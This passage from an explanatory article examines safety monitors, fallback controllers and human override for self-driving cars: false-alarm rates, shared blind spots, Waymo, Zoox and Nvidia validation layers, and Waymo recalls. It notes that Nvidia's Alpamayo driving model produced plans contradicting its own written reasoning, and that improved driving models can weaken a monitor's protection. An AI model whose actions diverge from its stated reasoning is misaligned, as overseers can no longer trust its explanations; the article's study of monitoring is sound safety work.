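*AutoAgent0* also compares the system with six alternatives on 160 of the Fail2Drive routes. SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 64 percent of them and AutoAgent0 on 84 percent, while the alternatives succeeded on 46 to 61 percent. A braking rule based on RSS achieved 56 percent, and a controller that adjusted only the car's speed achieved 49 percent, partly because braking could leave the car stuck.

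The comparison probably understates what the alternatives can do. Each could replace the driving model's trajectory only with one that scored higher on AutoAgent0's own measure, which also rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing, the RSS rule triggered a braking request, but the original plan scored higher and the car drove on into a collision. A monitor with direct control of the brakes could have applied them regardless of the scores.

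AutoAgent0 keeps checking while a manoeuvre runs, and can interrupt it if a new hazard appears or the car isn't making progress. These checks are less thorough than the full check a manoeuvre must pass before it starts. When the manoeuvre ends, the driving model regains control if one of its new trajectories passes the full check.

Even so, the recovery system can persist with its own errors. In one run, a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, repeatedly misjudged how a blocking vehicle was moving and where there was room to pass. It switched from creeping forward to swerving left and back to creeping, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's motion at first, but it kept the car waiting, which left time to notice and correct the mistake before passing on the right.

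The biggest obstacle to using AutoAgent0 on the road is how long it takes to make decisions. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the model used in the main tests, a recovery decision took a median of 4.2 seconds, and the simulator was paused during that time. A real car at 45 mph would travel 84 metres before the decision arrived. According to the paper, the safety results don't show that the system could protect a car during such a delay, and a real car would need independent low-level safety control. A fast fallback could brake the car first, and the slower system could then work out how to get it moving again.

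## False alarms, shared blind spots and the case for a separate monitor

Any monitor with power over the brakes can also stop a car that was driving correctly. The usual argument for giving it that power has three premises:

1. When the monitor and the driving software disagree, the monitor is right more often.
2. The monitor fails for different reasons, so it catches errors that the driving software can't.
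3. The monitor's interventions prevent more harm than they cause.

The first premise is often false, even for a very accurate monitor, because a good self-driving car is rarely in danger. The argument can still hold without it, but only if needless interventions do very little harm.

### When danger is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks the planned trajectory ten times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each check. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the driving software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms for every real one, even if it catches every mistake.

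This monitor is right in 999,999 checks out of a million, but it agrees with the driving software in nearly all of those. When the two disagree, the driving software is right 360 times out of 361. Half of the alarms would be real only if the chance of a false alarm fell to one in 360 million per check.

The estimate somewhat overstates the number of needless stops, because false alarms tend to come in runs. If they come in runs of five, as when a reflection causes errors on five checks in a row, each run causes only one needless stop, and the car makes one every 139 hours. But better driving software raises the ratio of false alarms to real ones. If dangerous mistakes become ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, there are 3,600 false alarms for every real one.

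Emergency braking in ordinary cars shows that a far better ratio is possible. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained braking system that the carmaker Li Auto installed in hundreds of thousands of cars. Over a billion kilometres, the system had more than 100 correct activations for every false one, and accident-free mileage was 35 percent higher than with a system that used only hand-written rules.

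Part of the explanation is probably that people need help more often than good driving software does. Suppose human drivers need emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, and the system brakes needlessly once in 100,000 hours. That makes 100 needed brakings for every needless one. If the same system were installed in a self-driving car that needs help once in 10,000 hours, there would be ten needed brakings for every needless one.

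The ratio also depends on how the company decides which activations were correct. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) argues that developers need road tests to discover what triggers false alarms, because simulators and test tracks can't reproduce everything. But activations on real roads are hard to classify, because once the car or its driver has braked, nobody can observe whether a crash would have followed.

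### Needless braking on the road

Drivers call this phantom braking, and US regulators have collected complaints about it for years. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints about emergency braking in around 3 million Hondas, and reports of 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes that might be related. NHTSA (2025) reviewed 475 reports in another investigation, which covered about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. Three of those reports alleged a crash. Honda suggested that some customers hadn't understood the system. Many customers said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

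These figures suggest that at most one or two needless stops in a hundred lead to a crash. The true share is probably lower, since people are more likely to report a stop that ended in a crash. The share could be higher for robotaxis, though, because nobody on board can press the accelerator to end the braking early.

False alarms can also become much less common. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA had 300 reports of unexpected braking when it opened its investigation. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and NHTSA counted 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because it had found little danger, as the cars had stayed in their lanes and hadn't slowed enough for the vehicle behind to hit them.

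Zoox's robotaxis did more damage: NHTSA (2025) linked their sudden braking to four crashes and three injuries, in a fleet of only 258 vehicles. Two of the injured people were motorcyclists who ran into the back of a robotaxi (Claims Journal, 2025). According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the cars could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. Hard braking is especially dangerous in the second situation because the motorcyclist may hit the car.

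In ordinary cars, the benefits of automatic braking almost certainly outweigh this harm. Wang, Zhan and colleagues cite research finding that it cut rear-end crashes by 50 percent and daylight crashes with pedestrians by 27 percent. That is good evidence for the third premise when a person is driving, but weaker evidence for a self-driving car, whose software should already prevent most of those crashes.

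### When an uncertain alarm justifies braking

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that braking would then prevent, and *C* the average harm done by a needless stop. Braking does more good than harm if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, rearranged, if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose hitting a pedestrian does 100 units of harm and a rear-end crash does 5. If one needless stop in a hundred causes a rear-end crash, *C* is 0.05, and the monitor should brake whenever the danger has more than a 0.05 percent chance of being real. The earlier monitor meets this threshold, although only 0.3 percent of its alarms are real. Its 360 false alarms do 18 units of harm for every 100 units it prevents. In dense, fast traffic, where one needless stop in ten might cause a crash, the same false alarms would do 180 units of harm, and the car would be safer without the monitor.

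Even in the favourable case, the monitor causes between three and four rear-end crashes for each pedestrian it saves, and the people in the cars behind never agreed to that risk. A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day would also brake hard for no reason about once every three days, and its passengers might well go back to taxis with drivers.

A gentler intervention requires less evidence. Easing off the accelerator does almost no harm, so a monitor can do it on very weak evidence and save full braking for stronger evidence. *Vision Zero* (2019) makes a similar case for preventive braking that builds up gradually. It explains that emergency braking is so abrupt that designers allow very few false alarms, even though the system then misses more dangers, and activate it only at low speeds. Gradual braking doesn't startle the driver behind, so designers can set it to react to more of the real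 dangers. But it needs more room, so the monitor would have to act sooner, with less evidence.

*Will it stop?* (2026) found that emergency braking in recent cars worked in every test below 40 km/h and less reliably at higher speeds, although there were too few tests to establish the trend statistically. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that systems in 2025 models also had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's new standard would require braking systems to activate at up to 90 mph, and in November 2026 the agency proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to comply. It also asked the public for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking.

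### What waiting for confirmation costs

Suppose a monitor brakes only when an obstacle appears in several scans in a row. A new false obstacle appears once in a million scans and has a 30 percent chance of remaining in each further scan. The table shows the benefit of waiting for more scans, and the drawback when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres in front of a car travelling at 45 mph. The car scans ten times a second and brakes at 7 m/s² as soon as the pedestrian has appeared in enough scans.

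| Scans required | Hours between needless stops | Share of alarms that are real | Speed at which the car hits the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0.3% | stops in time |
| 2 | 93 | 0.9% | 8 mph |
| 3 | 309 | 3% | 14 mph |
| 5 | 3,430 | 26% | 22 mph |

Requiring five scans makes needless stops more than a hundred times rarer. If the pedestrian were 60 metres away, the car could wait for all five and still have plenty of room to stop. So a monitor should wait while the car has room to spare, and stop waiting as the last moment to brake approaches. Uber's action suppression did roughly the opposite, delaying braking when little time was left.

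*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a better version of this rule, built for a research car in Munich. If an object is in the stretch of road that the car needs for stopping, the monitor normally brakes only after the object has been there for a set number of scans. If the object is already close and blocks enough of the path, the monitor brakes at once.

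The monitor can do this before it has measured the object's speed, which takes more than one scan. After that, it also predicts whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives. The car brakes only if that prediction holds over several scans, so one noisy measurement can't trigger braking.

### Fewer false alarms without the wait

The Munich monitor also avoids false alarms by ignoring everything outside the strip of road the car's body will pass over. Its shape matters most on tight bends. If the strip is too wide, the monitor mistakes kerbs and parked cars for obstacles in the car's path, and if it is too narrow, the monitor misses things at the strip's outer edge. Pan and colleagues simulated bends with an obstacle at that edge. Using a strip that follows the path of each corner of the car, their system detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented every collision.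 With one simpler shape it detected the obstacle too late, and with another it often missed it.

Monitors also raise false alarms because they are usually simpler than the software they check. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, gives the example of a monitor that draws a larger, rougher outline around another vehicle than the driving software does. The monitor then rejects a safe trajectory because it crosses that outline.

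Mehmed and colleagues propose that the monitor send its map of free space to the driving software, which then plans only within the area that both maps show as free. The resulting path may be less comfortable, but it passes the monitor's check. If the monitor detects a vehicle that doesn't exist, the car can often steer round the empty space instead of braking hard. A faulty map from the monitor can't make the plan less safe, because combining the two maps can only remove free space. Mehmed and colleagues proved that this prevents false alarms, assuming that the monitor and the driving software fail independently and never at the same time.

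How the car responds to an alarm also matters. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulations where only the second system detected a nonexistent object. Two designs with a fixed response braked severely and were less able to continue the trip. A car with no second system drove on normally.

### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off in Tempe

The car that killed the pedestrian in Tempe had a second braking system, which Volvo had installed at the factory. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible for two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system could easily misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems told it to brake.

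Uber had fixed both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority, so Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on. The NTSB says only that priority depends on the circumstances.

Such a rule is harder to write than it sounds. If both systems command braking, the car can follow the stronger command. But if the driving software is swerving round a pedestrian when the other system commands full braking, the tyres may not have enough grip for both. Still, nine months is a short time in car development, and Uber could have done this work before the crash.

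### Shared blind spots

The second premise is that the monitor and the driving software fail independently. Suppose the driving software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss only one in 100,000. Now suppose that one in ten of the driving software's misses has a cause that also makes the monitor miss the hazard, such as low sun shining into the cameras. Then both miss about one hazard in 9,200, which is almost eleven times as many. Improving the monitor would hardly help, because even if it missed only the hazards with a shared cause, both systems would still miss one in 10,000.

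The shared cause can be anywhere between the sensors and the brakes. Li Auto's braking model works from the tracked positions and speeds of other road users, so an error in the tracking reaches the model too. A monitor that used Cruise's mislabelled map would probably also have calculated that the car hadn't yet reached the outermost lane. Two networks with different designs may both fail to recognise a person lying in the road if neither was trained on examples of this.

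The Munich monitor is unusually independent. It has its own computer, brake control and lidar. The lidar sits low on the front of the car, where it can detect objects that the roof lidar misses. The main software sends the monitor only the planned trajectory. But both systems use lidar, so thick fog could blind them at the same time, whereas a radar would fail in different conditions.

A more independent monitor also raises more false alarms. A monitor that uses the same information as the driving software will rarely disagree with it about what is on the road, so it causes few needless stops but also catches few perception errors. A monitor with its own sensors can catch those errors, but its own mistakes will also make it disagree with the driving software. Developers therefore have to judge a monitor's independence and its false alarms together.

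### How better driving can weaken a monitor

Even a monitor with its own sensor and method isn't fully independent, because the driving software determines which emergencies the monitor faces. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested what happens to a monitor as machine-learned driving software improves. They saved five versions of the driving software during training and ran each on 2,400 trips in the CARLA simulator. The monitor ran hand-written software and used lidar, which the driving software didn't have. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the car was getting too close to stop.

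Terrosi and colleagues let each version drive until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares the second version of the driver with the fifth, which had the most training.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
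|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than the second without the monitor, but 18 percent more often with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

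The monitor still made every version of the driving software safer, so the result is not a reason to remove it. But it casts doubt on estimating safety by measuring the monitor's success rate once and applying it to each new version. Averaged over all traffic conditions, this method would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 percent. Developers can keep the same trajectory check when they retrain the planner, but they have to test the whole car again to find out how well the check now works.

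The simulated cars crashed unrealistically often, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. The replay also left out any harm from false alarms. The monitor gave a false alarm in 0.4 to 1 percent of time steps, which at ten steps a second is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. That is too often for use on a road, and a monitor with a stricter threshold would probably have prevented fewer crashes.

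### What Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia have built

All three companies now combine a trained driving model with a separate check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an onboard AI-based validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

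Waymo calls this layer independent, but it may share some of the driving model's blind spots. In its earlier account of the system, Waymo says that the objects and road features inside this model can be used to validate trajectories during driving. The part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on these outputs and the model overlooks a pedestrian, the layer may overlook the same pedestrian. Waymo doesn't say how much the layer relies on these outputs.

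Zoox says its collision check uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a trajectory is safe or whether it should intervene. That should protect against more errors than checking the driving software's own list of objects. But Zoox doesn't say whether the check has its own sensors, or whether the two perception systems were trained on the same data.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but doesn't explain what the checks measure or what happens when one fails. There would be many errors to check for, because Alpamayo's plans often contradicted its own written reasoning about pedestrians.

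None of these descriptions gives the number of interventions, the share that were needless or the number of dangers the check missed. Without those figures, outsiders can't test whether any of the three premises holds for these cars. Zoox has published the method behind its safety case, but Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* notes that it rests on the company's own assumptions and isn't an independent certification.

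Zoox says it has 3 million miles of real driving, which is 150,000 hours at an average of 20 mph. If the car needs help once in 10,000 hours, its collision check would have faced only about 15 real dangers. That is enough driving to measure how often the check raises false alarms, but too few dangers to tell whether it misses one in ten or one in a hundred. On the same assumptions, Waymo's 200 million miles would have included about 1,000 real dangers, so Waymo could probably measure both rates.

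### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo argues that in pure end-to-end driving, engineers can't easily work out how the single network reaches a decision. It presents its validation layer as the answer to this weakness and calls the extra layer "non-negotiable" for driverless cars at scale.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" and that a car can't refresh the page and try again. Thirumalai added that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates at. Neither the interview nor Waymo's own article gives results from those trials. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

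Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies on the other side but doesn't quote a reply from any of them. Tesla's closest answer is Elluswamy's separate argument that nobody can write down every judgement a driver makes. The same objection could also apply to a monitor. If its rules forbid crossing into the oncoming lane, it will stop the car from crossing even when that is safe. Terrosi and colleagues similarly worry that a driving system could learn bold moves that it can complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking by the monitor.

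This is a reason to write the monitor's rules carefully, but it doesn't show that an end-to-end car is better off without one. Pek and Althoff's monitor worked without information about how the planner chose its path, so a company can train its driving model end to end and still add a separate check, as Waymo does.

The disagreement is therefore more about evidence than design. Waymo could run its driving model through the same simulated emergencies with and without the validation layer, then publish how many crashes the layer prevented and how many crashes and needless stops it caused. If the layer prevented few crashes, that would support the companies that rely on a single network.

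## Override by people: safety operators, remote staff and recalls

If the driving software and any automatic monitor are both wrong, only a person can correct the car. That person may be in the driver's seat, in a distant office or in the back of the car. Staff at the company can also restrict or change the whole fleet. The table gives an example of how long people took to act in some of these roles.

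| Who acted | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Test operator in the car | Uber, taking over after an alert | 3 seconds |
| Remote staff | Cruise, connecting after a collision | up to 5 seconds |
| Company restricting its fleet | Waymo, after a car didn't stop for floodwater | same day |
| Company changing its software | Waymo, after a car passed a school bus | 8 weeks |

At 45 mph a car travels 60 metres in three seconds and 100 metres in five. The automatic switch described earlier could wait until the same car was about 38 metres from an obstacle before acting. The car would travel 6 metres during the check and brake delay, then 32 metres as the braking builds up and stops it.

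### The operator in the driver's seat

According to the NTSB, Uber's operators were its main safeguard in emergencies. The operator in Tempe took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, 0.18 seconds after the car's alert, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. Hardly anyone can hear an alert, look up and grab the wheel that quickly, so the operator had probably already seen the pedestrian.

A takeover earlier in the same trip gives a better idea of how long an operator needs. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that automated driving was ending, and the operator took control three seconds later. This is one measurement of one person, but it is close to Exponent's estimate of 2 to 3 seconds for a driver at night. At 45 mph, an operator who takes three seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 89 metres to stop, so the alert would have to come about 4.4 seconds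 before the car would otherwise hit something.

An operator who is watching the road doesn't need an alert to intervene. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the Tempe crash or made it less severe, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019). That seems right, though the margin was small. An operator with a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds would have had to notice the pedestrian 3.4 to 4.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. The pedestrian entered the lane next to the car's 3.9 seconds before impact.

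People can also react more slowly when supervising a car than when driving it. An operator who sees a pedestrian may wait to see whether the car will brake by itself. At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres during each second of waiting. Companies can reduce this delay by telling operators to take over whenever they are unsure, and by accepting that many takeovers will be unnecessary.

Keeping operators attentive is harder. The Uber operator had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip. Managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did, and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car. The NTSB criticised the company for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

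Safety operators find it harder to stay attentive as the software improves, because they have to intervene less often. If a car needs help once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 2,000 hours a year will wait five years on average for the first emergency. A camera that checks whether the operator is looking at the road would have detected the phone use in Tempe, but it can't detect whether someone looking straight ahead is paying attention.

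### Remote staff advise the car

A driverless car has no operator on board, but it can contact remote staff, who usually advise it and leave the driving to the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines remote assistance, as the industry does, as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. At Waymo, for example, the car can send a question for an agent to answer. Zoox's version, TeleGuidance, lets staff suggest a path round an obstacle, but the car's software does the driving.

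This arrangement lets the car keep steering and braking if the connection fails, but a remote agent may have no quick way to overrule the software.

Even if remote staff had been able to brake the car directly, they might not have been able to help in the Cruise crash. The car began its pull-over 1.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and stopped about seven seconds after that. If the staff connected five seconds after the impact and needed three seconds to understand the camera images, they would have had less than a second to intervene. If the car had stayed where it was, they would have had as long as they needed.

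Waymo's staff had more time after one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The child reported minor injuries. Remote staff did not prevent the collision, but a person was involved before the car pulled over, as Koopman recommends.

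### A wrong answer in Austin

A car that stops and asks for help gives remote staff time to think, but they can still give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so state law required drivers to stop.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hit.

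In this case the car had made the right decision, and a person's answer led it to make the wrong one. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, explained why the agent answered "No", or said whether the software was still detecting the stop arms when the car set off. If it was, the software gave the agent's answer more weight than its own measurements.

Waymo could reduce this risk by letting one agent's "yes" keep the car still but requiring a second agent to agree with a "no". A mistaken "yes" keeps the car behind its stop line for perhaps another minute, whereas a mistaken "no" could kill a child. Two people looking at the same unclear image could still easily make the same mistake.

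The investigators' documents don't show that remote staff generally caused the Austin violations. Waymo attributes the earlier ones to its software, and the NTSB is still investigating the others, including one that happened two days later.

### Passengers and police officers

A Waymo passenger can tell the car to pull over by pressing a button on its screen or in the phone app, and can also call support staff. This helps a passenger who feels ill or notices that the car is going the wrong way. The button is much less useful in an emergency, because the software still has to choose a place to stop and drive there. A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so its passengers can't take over the driving.

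In May 2026, a Waymo car carrying a couple from the San Francisco area sped through a freeway construction zone with police behind it, as Wilkins reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Even pulling over might have been risky, since the software would have had to choose a stopping place in a zone it should never have entered. Often there is no passenger, as with the Cruise car, the Waymo car in Austin and the one that failed to stop for floodwater.

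Police officers can override a car from outside, but only if it recognises what they want. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a Waymo car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing all the traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. This worked because the software responded to a vehicle in its way, but the manoeuvre put the officer at risk.

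Hand signals depend even more on the software. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars partly because of a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As with the Cruise car and the pedestrian, something important was still there after the car could no longer detect it. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

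### When every car makes the same mistake

Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so if one misreads a sign that most human drivers would probably read correctly, the others may misread it too. Correcting one car doesn't correct the others, so the company has to change the software or restrict where the cars can drive.

The flood case shows how quickly a company can restrict its cars. On 20 April 2026, in a simple case of persistence, a Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its 3,791 cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely.

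Waymo could do this before it knew how to correct the software. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall report in May. But a restriction also stops trips that would have been safe, and it protects people only in the situations it covers.

When a company recalls its robotaxis, it files a report on the defect and its remedy with NHTSA. The cars usually don't go to a garage, and the company may already have updated all of them over the internet. The update, or a restriction on the cars' operation, overrides the error. The recall puts the error on public record and lets the regulator check later whether the remedy worked.

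### School buses, before and after the fix

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a software change can introduce an error across a fleet. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

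NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a particularly bad incident. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then steered around the front of it and drove down its whole left side, past the extended stop arm and near students getting off.

Waymo's own account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the following dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
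| 22 September | first known case |
| October | engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix early |
| 5 to 17 November | the fix reaches all 3,067 cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The fix came eight weeks after the first known case. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week at the time, so they covered roughly 16 million miles before the fix. An error that occurs once in a million miles would have occurred about 16 times over that distance. Rare errors show up much sooner in a fleet of this size than in a few test cars, but they also keep recurring across the fleet until someone corrects them.

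Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the error and no collisions. Its safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, a reasonable comparison given that five human drivers passed the bus in Austin in January. But the error was predictable and limited to certain hours, so Waymo could have stopped driving at school times, as Austin's school district had asked. Stopping for a few hours on school days would have protected students whatever the cause of the error. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

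In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But violations continued, and the NTSB looked into another one in Austin on 25 March 2026 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether an earlier fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

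That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the fix failed. The first known case came eight weeks before the fix, and almost a year had passed since the fix. If NHTSA had found 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the 50 weeks afterwards, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the rate had fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6. The true numbers aren't public. The later incidents may also have different causes, as the one on 12 January appears to, and a change to the software's priorities can't stop a remote agent from giving a wrong answer.

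Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, as happened in Waymo's first known case. Schools are also closed for much of the summer.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had even more trouble with closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 entries into construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing a lane.

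Waymo says that when a car entered a construction zone, the software might have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second error can occur even if perception works perfectly, because the car may detect the cones and still rank driving between them as the best option. A collision check could approve that choice if the closed lane was empty.

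Five of the six entries in Phoenix happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. This suggests a quick override in which staff block a lane or ramp for every other car after the first car's mistake there. The filing doesn't give the time between entries, so it's unclear how many this would have prevented.

The June remedy made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and allowed remote staff to do more for a car that had entered a construction zone. Slowing down is especially useful because it gives those staff more time. If they need eight seconds to connect and understand the scene, a car travels about 230 metres in that time at 65 mph, compared with 90 metres at 25 mph.

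Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but the problem came back in the autumn. The table combines the June filing with Rivers's (2026) account of a second recall in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Dates in 2026 | Known entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
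| 18 May | 7 | restricted freeway driving again and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | made another software update |
| 9 November | 3 | stopped driverless freeway trips |

Cars entered closed lanes again after three attempts to prevent it. The three entries on 9 November came three days after the latest update. Giving control back to driving software, or lifting a restriction on a whole fleet, is risky when the original error may still be there.

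California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The second recall covers 4,488 cars, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

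Waymo says the autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, and called the incidents "largely isolated". But 11 entries are too few to show that the danger is small. Even if each one had a 20 percent chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 9 percent chance that none of the 11 did. Construction workers on foot would also have very little protection from a car at freeway speed.

According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible way to check a fix because someone in each car can brake, but it brings back the problem of keeping that person attentive. At freeway speeds, a car travels almost 90 metres during a three-second response, before it begins to slow.

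### Which errors people can catch in time

People are too slow to correct most errors that lead to a collision within a few seconds, so automatic systems have to handle them. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car at 45 mph, an operator with a foot over the brake has about half a second to react, and remote staff cannot respond in time.

An attentive operator can prevent a collision that develops over four or five seconds, as the one in Tempe did. Remote staff need longer to intervene, unless the car has already stopped. They are most useful when a car is waiting at an obstacle, has just been in a collision, or has entered a closed road that is empty for the next few hundred metres.

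Even then, someone or something has to alert them. A car requests help when its software detects a problem, but the software of a car that persists with a wrong decision may classify the situation as normal. The Waymo car in Austin sent a question about the bus, but a car's failure to recognise a construction zone would not trigger a question about it. Constantly watching every car in a fleet of Waymo's size would require thousands of people, and they would have the same trouble staying attentive as test operators.

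The alert therefore has to come from another source, such as a map of planned closures, a passenger's call or a separate monitor. A monitor that only slows the car and sends images to a person can act on weak evidence, because a false alarm does little harm. The person can judge things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a gap between two cones is an entrance for construction vehicles.

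When many cars share an error, a restriction can stop the others from repeating it, even if nobody could have corrected the first car in time. Waymo's response to the flood shows that one incident can be enough to justify a restriction. But a restriction comes too late to protect people endangered by the first car to make the mistake, so that car still needs a working monitor and fallback on board.
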